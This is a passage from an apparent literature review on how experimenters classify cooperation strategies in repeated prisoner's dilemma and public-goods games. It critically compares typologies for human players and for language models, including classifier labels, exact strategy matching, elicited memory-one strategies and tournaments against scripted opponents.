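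In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from many experiments and concluded that five strategies cover the large majority of people: Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's previous move. When Heller and Tubul assigned each person in these data to the closest of the five, 29 per cent went to Always Defect, 26 per cent to Tit-for-Tat, 22 per cent to Grim, 20 per cent to Suspicious Tit-for-Tat and 3 per cent to Always Cooperate.

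Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, took a more direct approach and had people design strategies that then played in their place. Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Grim made up the majority of their choices. The interface also offered versions of Grim and Tit-for-Tat with longer memories, but according to Heller and Tubul 91 per cent of people chose a memory-one strategy. A 2013 version of the study, *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, reports that asking for strategies had a negligible effect on how people behaved, and that few people chose Win-Stay-Lose-Shift despite its theoretical advantages. It also compared the strategies people chose with those that statistical methods inferred from the moves alone, and found that the methods recovered the chosen strategies fairly well under some conditions.

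The share of people who play each strategy can change with how the game is run. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of running a game with an uncertain end. Even with the same discount rate (how much less a later round counts), people defected more and played Grim less when they expected longer interactions.

### Clusters in place of a list

Heller and Tubul dropped the list and let k-means group people by how often they cooperated in the first round and after each of the four histories. The last two columns here apply the contrasts from the previous section to their figures:

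| Cluster resembles | Share | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 29% | 7% | 18% | 16% | 9% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | 20% | 22% | 95% | 39% | 52% | 7% | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Grim | 21% | 74% | 96% | 26% | 16% | 7% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 25% | 85% | 98% | 29% | 75% | 6% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Always Cooperate | 5% | 80% | 94% | 61% | 56% | 61% | 0.14 | 0.19 |

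This procedure differs from Dal Bó and Fréchette's but produces nearly the same five groups in nearly the same proportions. The three middle clusters, which contain two-thirds of the people, are almost identical to one another in how they play after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. They differ in their first move and in what they do after only one player has defected.

The clusters also differ systematically from the textbook strategies. People in the Tit-for-Tat cluster, for example, sometimes repeat their own last move instead of copying their partner's, so their persistence is 0.23 rather than zero. Accounting for these differences improves the fit. The five clusters score 85.3 per cent on Heller and Tubul's completeness scale, compared with 77.8 per cent for the five textbook strategies with constant error rates and 81 per cent for all 32 deterministic memory-one strategies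 together. The gap between the clusters and the five textbook strategies narrows in the second half of each session, because people play more like the textbook strategies as they gain experience.

The mix of clusters varies greatly with the game. When SizeBad is close to zero, about 40 per cent of people are in the Tit-for-Tat cluster, and the Grim and Always Cooperate clusters have 20 to 25 per cent each. When it is close to 100 per cent, about 70 per cent are in the Always Defect cluster and 20 per cent in the Suspicious Tit-for-Tat cluster. Heller and Tubul also find that strategies tend to be more common in the games where they earn more. This makes it hard to think of the types as kinds of people, because many of those who play Always Defect when SizeBad is high would presumably play something else if it were low.

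### The case for one noisy rule

Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, explains the variety differently, arguing from four experiments that a single rule, semi-grim, summarises play well both in aggregate and for individual players. A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with probability x if only one player defected, regardless of which one. In memory-one notation, this strategy is (1, x, x, 0), with x typically estimated at around 35 per cent.

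The title needs to be read with care, because semi-grim players do respond to their partner's last move, and just as strongly to their own. They are as likely to cooperate after being exploited as after exploiting someone, so p_CD − p_DC is zero. That difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, and both are exactly 0.5 for any semi-grim player.

Semi-grim also has a theoretical basis. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that it can be an equilibrium. A player is willing to randomise only if both moves have the same expected total payoff, and this condition determines x. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equilibrium exists when the chance of another round is at least 0.6. The value of x falls from one third when that chance is 0.6 to about 0.10 when it is 0.8. But it's doubtful that people do this calculation. *Inequity Aversion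 and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2021) found that people's strategies were stable across 12 experiments and uncorrelated with the parameters of the game, and that only the share of players of each type changed.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2018) reanalysed 145,000 decisions with data-mining techniques meant to give deterministic strategies the best chance of fitting the data, but semi-grim still fitted better. In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), they settled on three types: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both kinds of cooperator play semi-grim but differ in how often they cooperate in the first round. When Heller and Tubul fitted these types to their own data, strong cooperators cooperated in the first round 89 per cent of the time and cautious ones 30 per cent. The two sides agree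 that a quarter to a third of people almost always defect, but disagree about whether the rest play differently from one another after the first round.

Heller and Tubul reply that semi-grim is largely an effect of averaging. Here is how often people in each cluster cooperated after one player had defected alone, with the number of such cases:

| Cluster resembles | After being exploited (CD) | After exploiting (DC) |
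|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 16% of 957 | 9% of 3,653 |
| Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | 39% of 2,603 | 52% of 2,908 |
| Grim | 26% of 2,500 | 16% of 2,165 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 29% of 4,158 | 75% of 1,814 |
| Always Cooperate | 61% of 787 | 56% of 467 |
| Everyone | 31% of 11,005 | 35% of 11,007 |

The bottom row looks semi-grim, with nearly equal rates of 31 and 35 per cent, partly because clusters with more cases count for more. People in the Always Defect cluster do a third of all the exploiting and hardly ever cooperate afterwards, while people in the Tit-for-Tat cluster seldom exploit anyone and usually cooperate afterwards when they do. Weighting each cluster by its number of members instead of its number of cases changes the two rates to 28 and 38 per cent.

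This answers the aggregate version of the claim well, but the individual version less well. The 1,814 cases in the Tit-for-Tat cluster come to only about four per person, and the Grim cluster has about six per person. If someone cooperates after exploiting with a probability of 0.37, then over four cases they have about a 15 per cent chance of cooperating at least three times and about a 16 per cent chance of never cooperating. K-means would tend to put the first record with Tit-for-Tat and the second with Grim, even though both people have the same probability of cooperating. Some of the gap between 75 and 16 per cent must therefore come from chance.

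The comparison of fit is also inconclusive. The three semi-grim types score 83 per cent on the completeness scale, well above the five textbook strategies (77.8) and above three k-means clusters (79). Four clusters score 84.3 per cent and five score 85.3. K-means is at a disadvantage because it minimises distances rather than maximising fit to the choices. But five clusters have 25 adjustable response rates, compared with nine for the semi-grim types, and the scores come from the same choices that Heller and Tubul used to fit both.

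Asking people to state their strategies avoids the problem of luck. Heller and Tubul cite an experiment by Romero and Rosokha in which 124 people could specify any probability of cooperating after each outcome, so anyone who wanted to play semi-grim could choose it. By Heller and Tubul's reading, 39 per cent chose roughly Tit-for-Tat, 19 per cent Grim, 17 per cent Suspicious Tit-for-Tat and 12 per cent Always Defect. The other 13 per cent behaved randomly in a way that was hard to interpret. This seems to be the best evidence that copiers and grudge-holders are different people, at least in what they say they want to do. The game had a 95 per cent chance of another round, and a harsher game might have produced less variety.

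### Predicting cooperation without types

If people shared one rule after the first round, it should be possible to predict cooperation without sorting players into types. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) does this with a simple simulation. The simulated players learn from one game to the next whether to cooperate in the first round, and after that their play depends only on the outcome of the previous round. An earlier version, *Using Learning to Predict Average Cooperation* (Fudenberg and Karreskog, 2021), used data from 17 papers and found that the model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning algorithms that are harder to interpret. The model also predicts what would happen in longer sessions.

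Leaving out types makes the earlier paper's predictions only slightly worse, partly because its model predicts average cooperation, and populations with quite different members can have the same average. A semi-grim rule fitted to everyone will reproduce the pooled responses whether or not any one person follows it. The model also keeps one large difference between people, the opening move, which accounts for much of the difference between the clusters above. Still, a researcher who only wants to know how much a group will cooperate can do without types.

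Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, combined 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the game and fitted one formula to predict every player's individual moves. The formula predicted first moves from the features of the game, and later moves from those features, both players' previous moves and the round number. To test it, they predicted the moves in each version using a formula fitted to the other 29. It correctly predicted about 68 per cent of first moves and 86 per cent of later ones, compared with 48 and 62 per cent for predictions based on the average cooperation rate in the data.

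The player's own last move was the strongest predictor of the next one. But pooling players with different cooperation rates makes them look persistent, so differences between types can improve a single formula's predictions even if the formula doesn't include types. Nay and Vorobeychik's baseline used the population's average cooperation rate, not each player's own past rate, so their 24-point gain in predicting later moves combines real responses to earlier moves with differences between people.

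### A hundred rounds

Most of the games in Heller and Tubul's data are short. Montero-Porras and colleagues had 188 people in Brussels play 100 rounds without telling them how many there would be. Of these, 92 played with one fixed partner and 96 with a new partner every round. Both players had cooperated in the previous round 45 per cent of the time with fixed partners and 8 per cent of the time with changing partners.

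Montero-Porras and colleagues first grouped people only by how often they had experienced each of the four outcomes, which gave three clusters in each treatment. With fixed partners, 30 people had mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 had mostly experienced mutual defection, and 32 had experienced a mixture. The researchers then grouped the people within each cluster by how they responded, which produced eight sub-groups for fixed partners and eleven for changing partners.

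The two steps make sense because a low rate of cooperation means something different for a person whose partner always defects than for one whose partner is friendly. But nineteen sub-groups among 188 people average about ten people each, and one has only two members. The sub-groups' silhouette scores range from 0.30 to 0.69, so some overlap considerably. Montero-Porras and colleagues also see a kind of self-organisation in the fixed-partner games, where people in each sub-group only played with others from the same first-stage cluster. This is nearly automatic, since two partners always have the same number of rounds of mutual cooperation and of mutual defection.

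The long games show most clearly how players' behaviour changes over time. Montero-Porras and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to each sub-group for each quarter of the game. In these models, players move between unobserved states that each have their own response probabilities. One of the two cooperative sub-groups began by answering defection with defection, much like Tit-for-Tat. The other forgave more often and tried to restart cooperation after mutual defection, a bit like Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. After 25 rounds, both simply cooperated. Another sub-group had only two players, who were partners or at least had the same results. They explored for 25 rounds, defected for the next 50 and began cooperating in the last 25, so a typology based on rounds 26 to 75 would have classed them as defectors.

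### Public-goods games and the people left over

A public-goods game extends the dilemma to groups and lets players choose how much to cooperate. Each member receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. Researchers have classified the players of this game for more than a decade, and some players have always fitted none of the types. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect figures for this remainder, which range from 18.5 to 32 per cent. The figures measure different things, since the 32 per cent is the share of people whom one study could place in no other group, while the 18.5 per cent is the estimated probability of a random error at the start of the game.

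Hausladen and colleagues tried to explain this remainder using 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They first clustered the players by the shape of their contributions over time, using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis. Two people who both drop from full contribution to nothing count as similar even if one does so in round three and the other in round eight, whereas a round-by-round comparison would have separated them. This gave six clusters for the ten-round games, including steady free riders, steady cooperators and people who cooperate until some point and then stop for good.

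Hausladen and colleagues then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best account for a player's behaviour. They allowed each player to alternate between two sets of rewards, which they interpret as intentions to cooperate and to defect, and estimated how often players switched. In one cluster, the chance of switching was close to 50 per cent in every round. They call these people Switchers and count 628 of them across all the data, or 21.4 per cent.

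It isn't clear that this explains the leftover players. A player whose intention changes with a probability of one half each round is very hard to distinguish from a player with no intention. Hausladen and colleagues define Switchers by low correlation from one round to the next, frequent switching and frequent reversals. Somebody who contributed at random would probably meet all three criteria. Switchers also respond only weakly to what others contribute (a correlation of 0.14, against 0.41 for everyone else).

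Their share falls as games get longer, from 41 per cent in 7-round games to 34 per cent in 10-round games, 10 per cent in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people start out uncertain and settle down, which fits what Montero-Porras and colleagues saw in the first 25 rounds. Some of the decline may be statistical, because short random sequences look less persistent than they are, and this bias is much larger at seven rounds than at thirty. The games of different lengths also come from different experiments.

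The six clusters also overlap. They account for 29.5 per cent of the variation between trajectories, and 26.9 per cent of people are closer to another cluster than to their own.

### Types in one-shot games

A different way to look for types is to see whether people behave consistently across games. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, recruited 541 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who made 8,366 choices between them. Every round brought a new anonymous partner and new payoffs. R was always 10 and P always 5, but T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, which gives 121 different games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperation is safe, or pays only if the partner does the same, or pays only if the partner doesn't. K-means, applied to each person's cooperation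 rate in these four kinds of game, gave five clusters:

| Phenotype | Share | Cooperates when | In a prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T, so the partner can't end up ahead | Defects |
| Pessimist | 21% | S > P, so the worst case is as good as possible | Defects |
| Optimist | 20% | R > T, so the best case needs cooperation | Defects |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always | Cooperates |
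| Undefined | 12% | About half the time | Either |

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues tested these clusters more thoroughly than most. The same five appeared when they left out up to 55 per cent of the players, and repeated runs of the algorithm had an agreement score of 0.97 out of 1. When they shuffled choices between people, the clusters disappeared. The shuffling test rules out the possibility that everyone is alike and the groups are noise, but not that people vary along a continuum, because shuffling would also destroy any smooth variation between them.

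Cobo-López, Godoy-Lorite and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas*, used the same data for the most important test of a typology, predicting held-out choices. They divided the choices into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. Using the original phenotypes, they predicted 68.3 per cent of the held-out choices correctly. A block model, which groups people and games at the same time and finds the best number of groups for each, reached 71.4 per cent with around 20 groups of people, many of them tiny. The best result, 74.4 per cent, came from a model in which each person could mix three strategies in their own proportions, as most people did.

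The improvement from 71.4 to 74.4 per cent is evidence against sharply separate types. If each person mixes three strategies, people are spread between three extremes, and any border between groups is partly a matter of convenience. The Envious rule remained in every version, so the original phenotypes weren't arbitrary. However, none of the three models is a baseline that uses only a person's cooperation rate, so the figures don't show how much any of them adds to knowing that rate.

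We can learn little about repeated play from these experiments. Players get a new partner each time, so they can't reward, punish or forgive a partner for earlier moves. A Trustful player might play Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat or Grim in a longer game, since all three open with cooperation. The Envious, Pessimist and Optimist players, 71 per cent of the sample, follow rules that all prescribe the same move in every prisoner's dilemma, so only their choices in the other games distinguish them.

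### How firmly the data support conditional play, and types

People respond to what their partners do, and this is among the best-established findings in this literature. The clearest comparison holds a player's own last move fixed. In Heller and Tubul's three middle clusters, people who have just cooperated do so again 95 to 98 per cent of the time if the partner also cooperated, but only 26 to 39 per cent of the time if the partner defected. Breitmoser's semi-grim players show a similar drop. In public-goods games where people state in advance how much they would give for each possible contribution by the others, 61 per cent make their contribution depend on what the others give, according to a meta-analysis cited by Hausladen and colleagues. None of these results would occur if each person cooperated at a fixed rate regardless of what others did.

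Researchers still disagree about how many types there are and whether they are separate at all. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) review theory and experiments and conclude that theoretical models describe well the situations in which people cooperate, but have trouble predicting which strategies people use when a game has no fixed end. The tests so far are all incomplete. Heller and Tubul test their clusters on the same choices they used to form them, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predict new data but only averages, and Cobo-López and colleagues predict individual choices but only in games without a history. To make a convincing case for separate types in repeated play, researchers would have to predict how particular people respond to a new partner, more accurately than they could from each person's past cooperation rate and one rule shared by everyone.

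## Matching language models' moves to named strategies

Heller and Tubul had dozens of choices from each person, whereas experiments with language models usually produce separate games of about ten rounds. Researchers have often tried to label each of these games with the named strategy it most resembles. The statistical method economists use for people estimates each strategy's share of a whole population. For language models, researchers have instead trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories.

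### Training a classifier on simulated games

A classifier needs examples with known answers, and nobody knows which strategy a language model is following, if any. Simulated players solve this problem because the researcher chooses their strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, worked in four steps:

1. They simulated players who follow Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Some of these players never slip, and others make the wrong move 5 per cent of the time.
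2. They wrote each game as a sequence of pairs. Each pair combines the outcome of the previous round with the player's next move, such as "exploited, then defected".
3. They trained several kinds of classifier to name the strategy from the sequence: logistic regression, a random forest, a neural network and an LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward as it goes.
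4. They applied the best classifier to ten-round games between language models. They kept only the games in which it gave a single strategy a probability above 0.9 for both players.

Logistic regression and the random forest were nearly perfect on games without slips but did worse on games with them. The LSTM did best on games with slips, with about 94 per cent accuracy, so Huynh and colleagues used it on the language models.

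Win-Stay-Lose-Shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most common was Always Cooperate (31.7 per cent), followed by Win-Stay-Lose-Shift (29.6 per cent). Mistral Large's labels were spread more evenly, from 29.9 per cent for Tit-for-Tat to 19.7 per cent for Always Defect. If these shares are right, language models play very differently from people, who seldom choose Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

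The shares are open to doubt, with good reason. A probability above 0.9 means that one strategy fits much better than the other three, but it can still fit badly. If players slip in one round out of twenty, each extra departure from a strategy makes a record 19 times less likely under that strategy. Suppose a player departs from Tit-for-Tat in three rounds, from Always Cooperate in four, and from the other two strategies in many more. An ideal classifier would give Tit-for-Tat a probability of about 95 per cent. But a real Tit-for-Tat player with that slip rate would make three or more slips in only about 1 game in 100, so the player is probably following none of the four strategies. Huynh and colleagues also don't report how many games the cut-off excluded.

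The way they count labels causes another problem. When a game fits several strategies, they count it once for each. A game in which both players cooperate throughout fits Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, so it adds three labels to the total, while a game in which both always defect adds one. If a model played four games of the first kind and three of the second, each of the three cooperative strategies would get 27 per cent of the labels and Always Defect would get 20 per cent, which is close to the result for Mistral Large. There's no evidence that Mistral Large played this way, but the example shows that a model can get a balanced mix of labels without using a balanced mix of strategies.

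The findings also conflict. In the main text, models defect most when the prompt is in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese. In the appendix, they defect most in English, and Vietnamese produces the most unconditional cooperation. The labelling method probably explains this reversal, since the appendix uses only the classifier's labels, while the main text adds every strategy that fits. The paper's conclusion also describes Llama as frequently defaulting to Always Defect, although almost half of Llama's labels were for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift.

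### Checking the rules first

Han and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, later used a stricter procedure. Five models each played 2,000 ten-round games against themselves, producing 20,000 player records, two per game. Each model played every combination of ten payoff scales, five languages and four persona pairings ten times. A sixth model, reported only in the supplement, brings the total to 24,000 records.

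For each record, the software checks whether each of the same four strategies prescribes exactly what the player did in all ten rounds, given the history at the time. The answer can be one strategy, several or none. An LSTM chooses a label only where this check leaves the matter open. If several strategies fit, it has to pick one of them, and if none fits, it can pick any of the four. The results for all six models are:

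| Label | Records | Exactly one strategy fits | Several fit | None fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 11,312 | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Always Defect | 7,439 | 35.6% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | 2,972 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 2,277 | 5.4% | 0% | 94.6% |
| All | 24,000 | 23% | 17% | 60% |

About 60 per cent of the records match none of the four strategies. Only about 120 of the 24,000 match Tit-for-Tat alone, and about 70 match Win-Stay-Lose-Shift alone. For nearly all the other records with these two labels, the LSTM selected the closest of four strategies that all fit poorly. If a model's share of Tit-for-Tat labels rises from 10 to 20 per cent, Tit-for-Tat has become the closest match for more of its games, but the model may not have copied its partner perfectly in any of them.

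The shares are even less reliable because some games match several strategies. In about 4,170 records, the player cooperated in all ten rounds and the partner cooperated in at least the first nine, so Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift fit equally well. The LSTM labelled all of these records Always Cooperate. If it had labelled them Tit-for-Tat, that strategy's share of all labels would have been 27 per cent instead of 9, and Always Cooperate's share would have been 30 per cent instead of 47.

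High accuracy on simulated games doesn't help with either problem. Han and colleagues' LSTM was right 98.5 per cent of the time on games like those in its training data, 93.6 per cent when players made a mistake in one round out of ten, and 81.1 per cent when they made one in one round out of five. But every simulated player follows one of the four strategies, so these figures measure how well the LSTM tells the four apart. They don't apply to a player who follows some other rule or none.

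### What exact matching can show

Two of Han and colleagues' results don't depend on the LSTM. One is the distance to the nearest strategy, which is the number of rounds in which a player departed from the best-fitting of the four strategies. The table gives the average distance at the smallest and largest payoffs, along with the overall rates and the share of records that match exactly one strategy.

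| Model | Overall rate | Exactly one strategy fits | Distance, smallest payoffs | Distance, largest payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.415 | 6% | 1.70 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.435 | 57% | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.606 | 8% | 2.02 | 2.19 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.713 | 23% | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.751 | 19% | 0.48 | 1.36 |

As a baseline, if both players toss fair coins for ten rounds, the average distance to the nearest of the four strategies is about 3.3. Claude's and GPT's distances are lower, but a short distance doesn't prove that a player is following a strategy. A player who cooperates at random 80 per cent of the time departs from Always Cooperate in only two rounds out of ten on average. Players with very high or very low cooperation rates will always be close to one of the unconditional strategies.

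Claude and Qwen have almost the same overall cooperation rate, but Qwen usually cooperates or defects for a whole game, while Claude usually mixes the two moves. Most of this difference probably comes from the persona line in the prompt, since Qwen seldom cooperated when its prompt gave it the cooperative persona and usually did when it gave it the selfish one. A cooperation rate for each game would be enough to show the difference, which isn't evidence that the models respond differently to a partner.

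Unconditional play is also common. Constant cooperation accounts for 28.5 per cent of the records and constant defection for 11.1 per cent. Their combined share of 39.6 per cent is more than twice the 18.2 per cent expected if all eleven possible cooperation rates were equally common.

Some of this play is convincingly unconditional. In about 2,670 records, the player cooperated in all ten rounds even though the partner had defected at least once in the first nine. Tit-for-Tat, Grim and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift would all have defected in response. In the other 4,170 records of constant cooperation, the partner did not defect in the first nine rounds, so the player had no defection to react to.

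The records of constant defection are harder to interpret because an exact match depends on which strategies are on the list. Han and colleagues count them all as exact matches for Always Defect, but only because no other strategy on their list opens with defection. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which they leave out, also opens with defection and would fit equally well if the partner defected in the first nine rounds too. About a fifth of the people in Heller and Tubul's data were closest to Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, so it's a serious omission.

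### Asking a model for its whole strategy

Pal and colleagues avoid this guesswork by asking each model 50 times for a move after each possible outcome of the previous round, including outcomes that might never occur in self-play. The table shows the probabilities of cooperating in their first experiment. The last column gives the calculated long-run cooperation rate of each strategy against a partner who decides each move by coin toss.

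| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Rate against a coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | about 1 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Models with the same overall cooperation rate can have different strategies. All five models had a cooperation rate of 1.0 in full games of unannounced length, but against an opponent that chose each move by coin toss, their strategies would produce rates between 0 and 0.68. Different strategies can also produce similar rates. Claude and Llama would cooperate at almost the same rate against that opponent, although Claude never cooperates after being exploited and Llama does so about a quarter of the time.

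Once a strategy is known in full, it's possible to work out how it would do against any opponent. Pal and colleagues use this to test for three properties:

- **Nash equilibrium:** no opponent can earn more against the strategy than the strategy earns against a copy of itself.
- **Partner:** the strategy is a Nash equilibrium and always cooperates with a copy of itself.
- **Rival:** the strategy never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is. Always Defect is an example.

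In a game that never ends, all five models play partner strategies. If the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still Nash equilibria.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, narrowly fails to be a Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent who always defects, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting, starting with cooperation. The opponent therefore earns 5 and 1 points in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. In an endless game, the opponent gains nothing by defecting. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping, the opponent expects about 301 points instead of 300, because the 5 comes before the 1. Since the gain is only one point, Forgiver's failure to be a Nash equilibrium is a poor guide to how easily an opponent could exploit Claude.

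The strategies also depend on what the prompt includes. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of only the last one, Claude defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before, which a memory-one strategy can't do. Gemini's and Llama's two-round strategies were no longer Nash equilibria, even for a game with almost no chance of ending. Llama's strategy resembled generous Tit-for-Tat when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", but it became Grim when the prompt stated a stopping probability, at every value from 0.01 to 0.5.

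Fifty identical answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Pal and colleagues chose settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic. The answers show what a model does with one prompt, and a slightly different prompt might produce the opposite answer all fifty times.

A player's responses to the previous round also don't show how it responds to the approaching end of the game. When the prompt announced exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the final one in every game. The other four models cooperated throughout, although defecting in the final round earns a higher score whatever the partner does. GPT-5's overall cooperation rate fell only from 1.0 to 0.9, and no one could have predicted the change from the five probabilities in its memory-one strategy.

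### Playing against scripted opponents

Scripted opponents are a compromise, since the model plays real games but meets defections that it would never meet in cooperative self-play. Researchers then often summarise its responses as scores for traits. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) introduced such scores for language models, including "nice" (not defecting first) and "forgiving" (cooperating again after a partner's defection).

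In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and collected 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games are about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. Across these ten, the overall cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso then sorted models into types by how often they cooperated after the partner's last move:

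| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Affonso's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
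| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini 3 models clearly respond to their partners, but Affonso's distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less convincing. Affonso defines grudge-holders by their near-zero cooperation after a defection, yet GPT-4.1, classed as a strict reciprocator, cooperated less often after a defection than Gemini 3 Pro, classed as a grudge-holder. More importantly, this measure can't detect a grudge. Tit-for-Tat and Grim both defect whenever the partner has just defected. They differ only once the partner returns to cooperation, when Tit-for-Tat cooperates and Grim keeps defecting. To identify a grudge-holder, Affonso would have to analyse those rounds separately.

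Matching a model to unconditional defection adds little to what its overall cooperation rate already shows. A model that cooperates in 1.5 per cent of all rounds can't cooperate often after any common kind of history.

The set-up complicates comparisons between models. Nine frontier models played only against scripted opponents, once for each combination of game and opponent. The other 16, mostly smaller and cheaper models, also played against one another and themselves, with five repeats. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore faced different partners. Claude cooperated in 92.8 per cent of rounds after a partner cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano in 2.1 per cent. The difference in partners can't explain most of that gap, but it could matter a great deal for models with closer rates. Affonso also pools the responses from all ten cooperation games. If both sides cooperate more in some games than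 in others, pooling makes the model look more responsive to its partner than it is.

The prompt states the game's length, and the cooperative models differ most clearly in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and still in 56.9 per cent of tenth rounds. Gemini 3 Pro started at 86.9 per cent and stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, then never cooperated in round ten. Since the last round is only one move in ten, it has little effect on the overall rate, and two models could easily have similar rates but differ completely in that round.

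Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, provide a better test of whether equal cooperation rates conceal different responses. They ran seven tournaments with older models. Six included two language models and ten scripted strategies, and the seventh had three language models, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and a player that moves at random. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. The prompts stated the chance of the match ending after each round, which was 10 per cent in the two tournaments discussed below.

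| Tournament | Model | Overall rate | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly scripted | GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mostly scripted | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.852 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Three language models | GPT-4o mini | 0.957 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Three language models | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.958 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

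GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had nearly identical overall cooperation rates in the second tournament because both almost always kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, which was by far the most common history. But Claude returned to cooperation twice as often as GPT-4o mini after exploiting a partner, and more than twice as often after mutual defection.

This evidence is also limited because the other histories are rare. Judging by the population sizes and average match length, each of these two models defected only about 160 times in the whole tournament, so the last two columns can't rest on more moves than that. Many of those moves come from the same matches, so they aren't independent. The gaps between GPT-4o mini and Claude are probably too large to be due to chance alone, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

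A model's response profile can change greatly between tournaments. When the chance of the match ending was 10 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini had overall cooperation rates within 3 percentage points of each other, and both cooperated 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation. When that chance rose to 75 per cent in another tournament, Gemini's overall rate fell to 2 per cent and its rate after mutual cooperation fell to zero, while GPT-4o mini's overall rate rose to 96 per cent. Neither the models' overall rates nor their response profiles at 10 per cent would have predicted this split.

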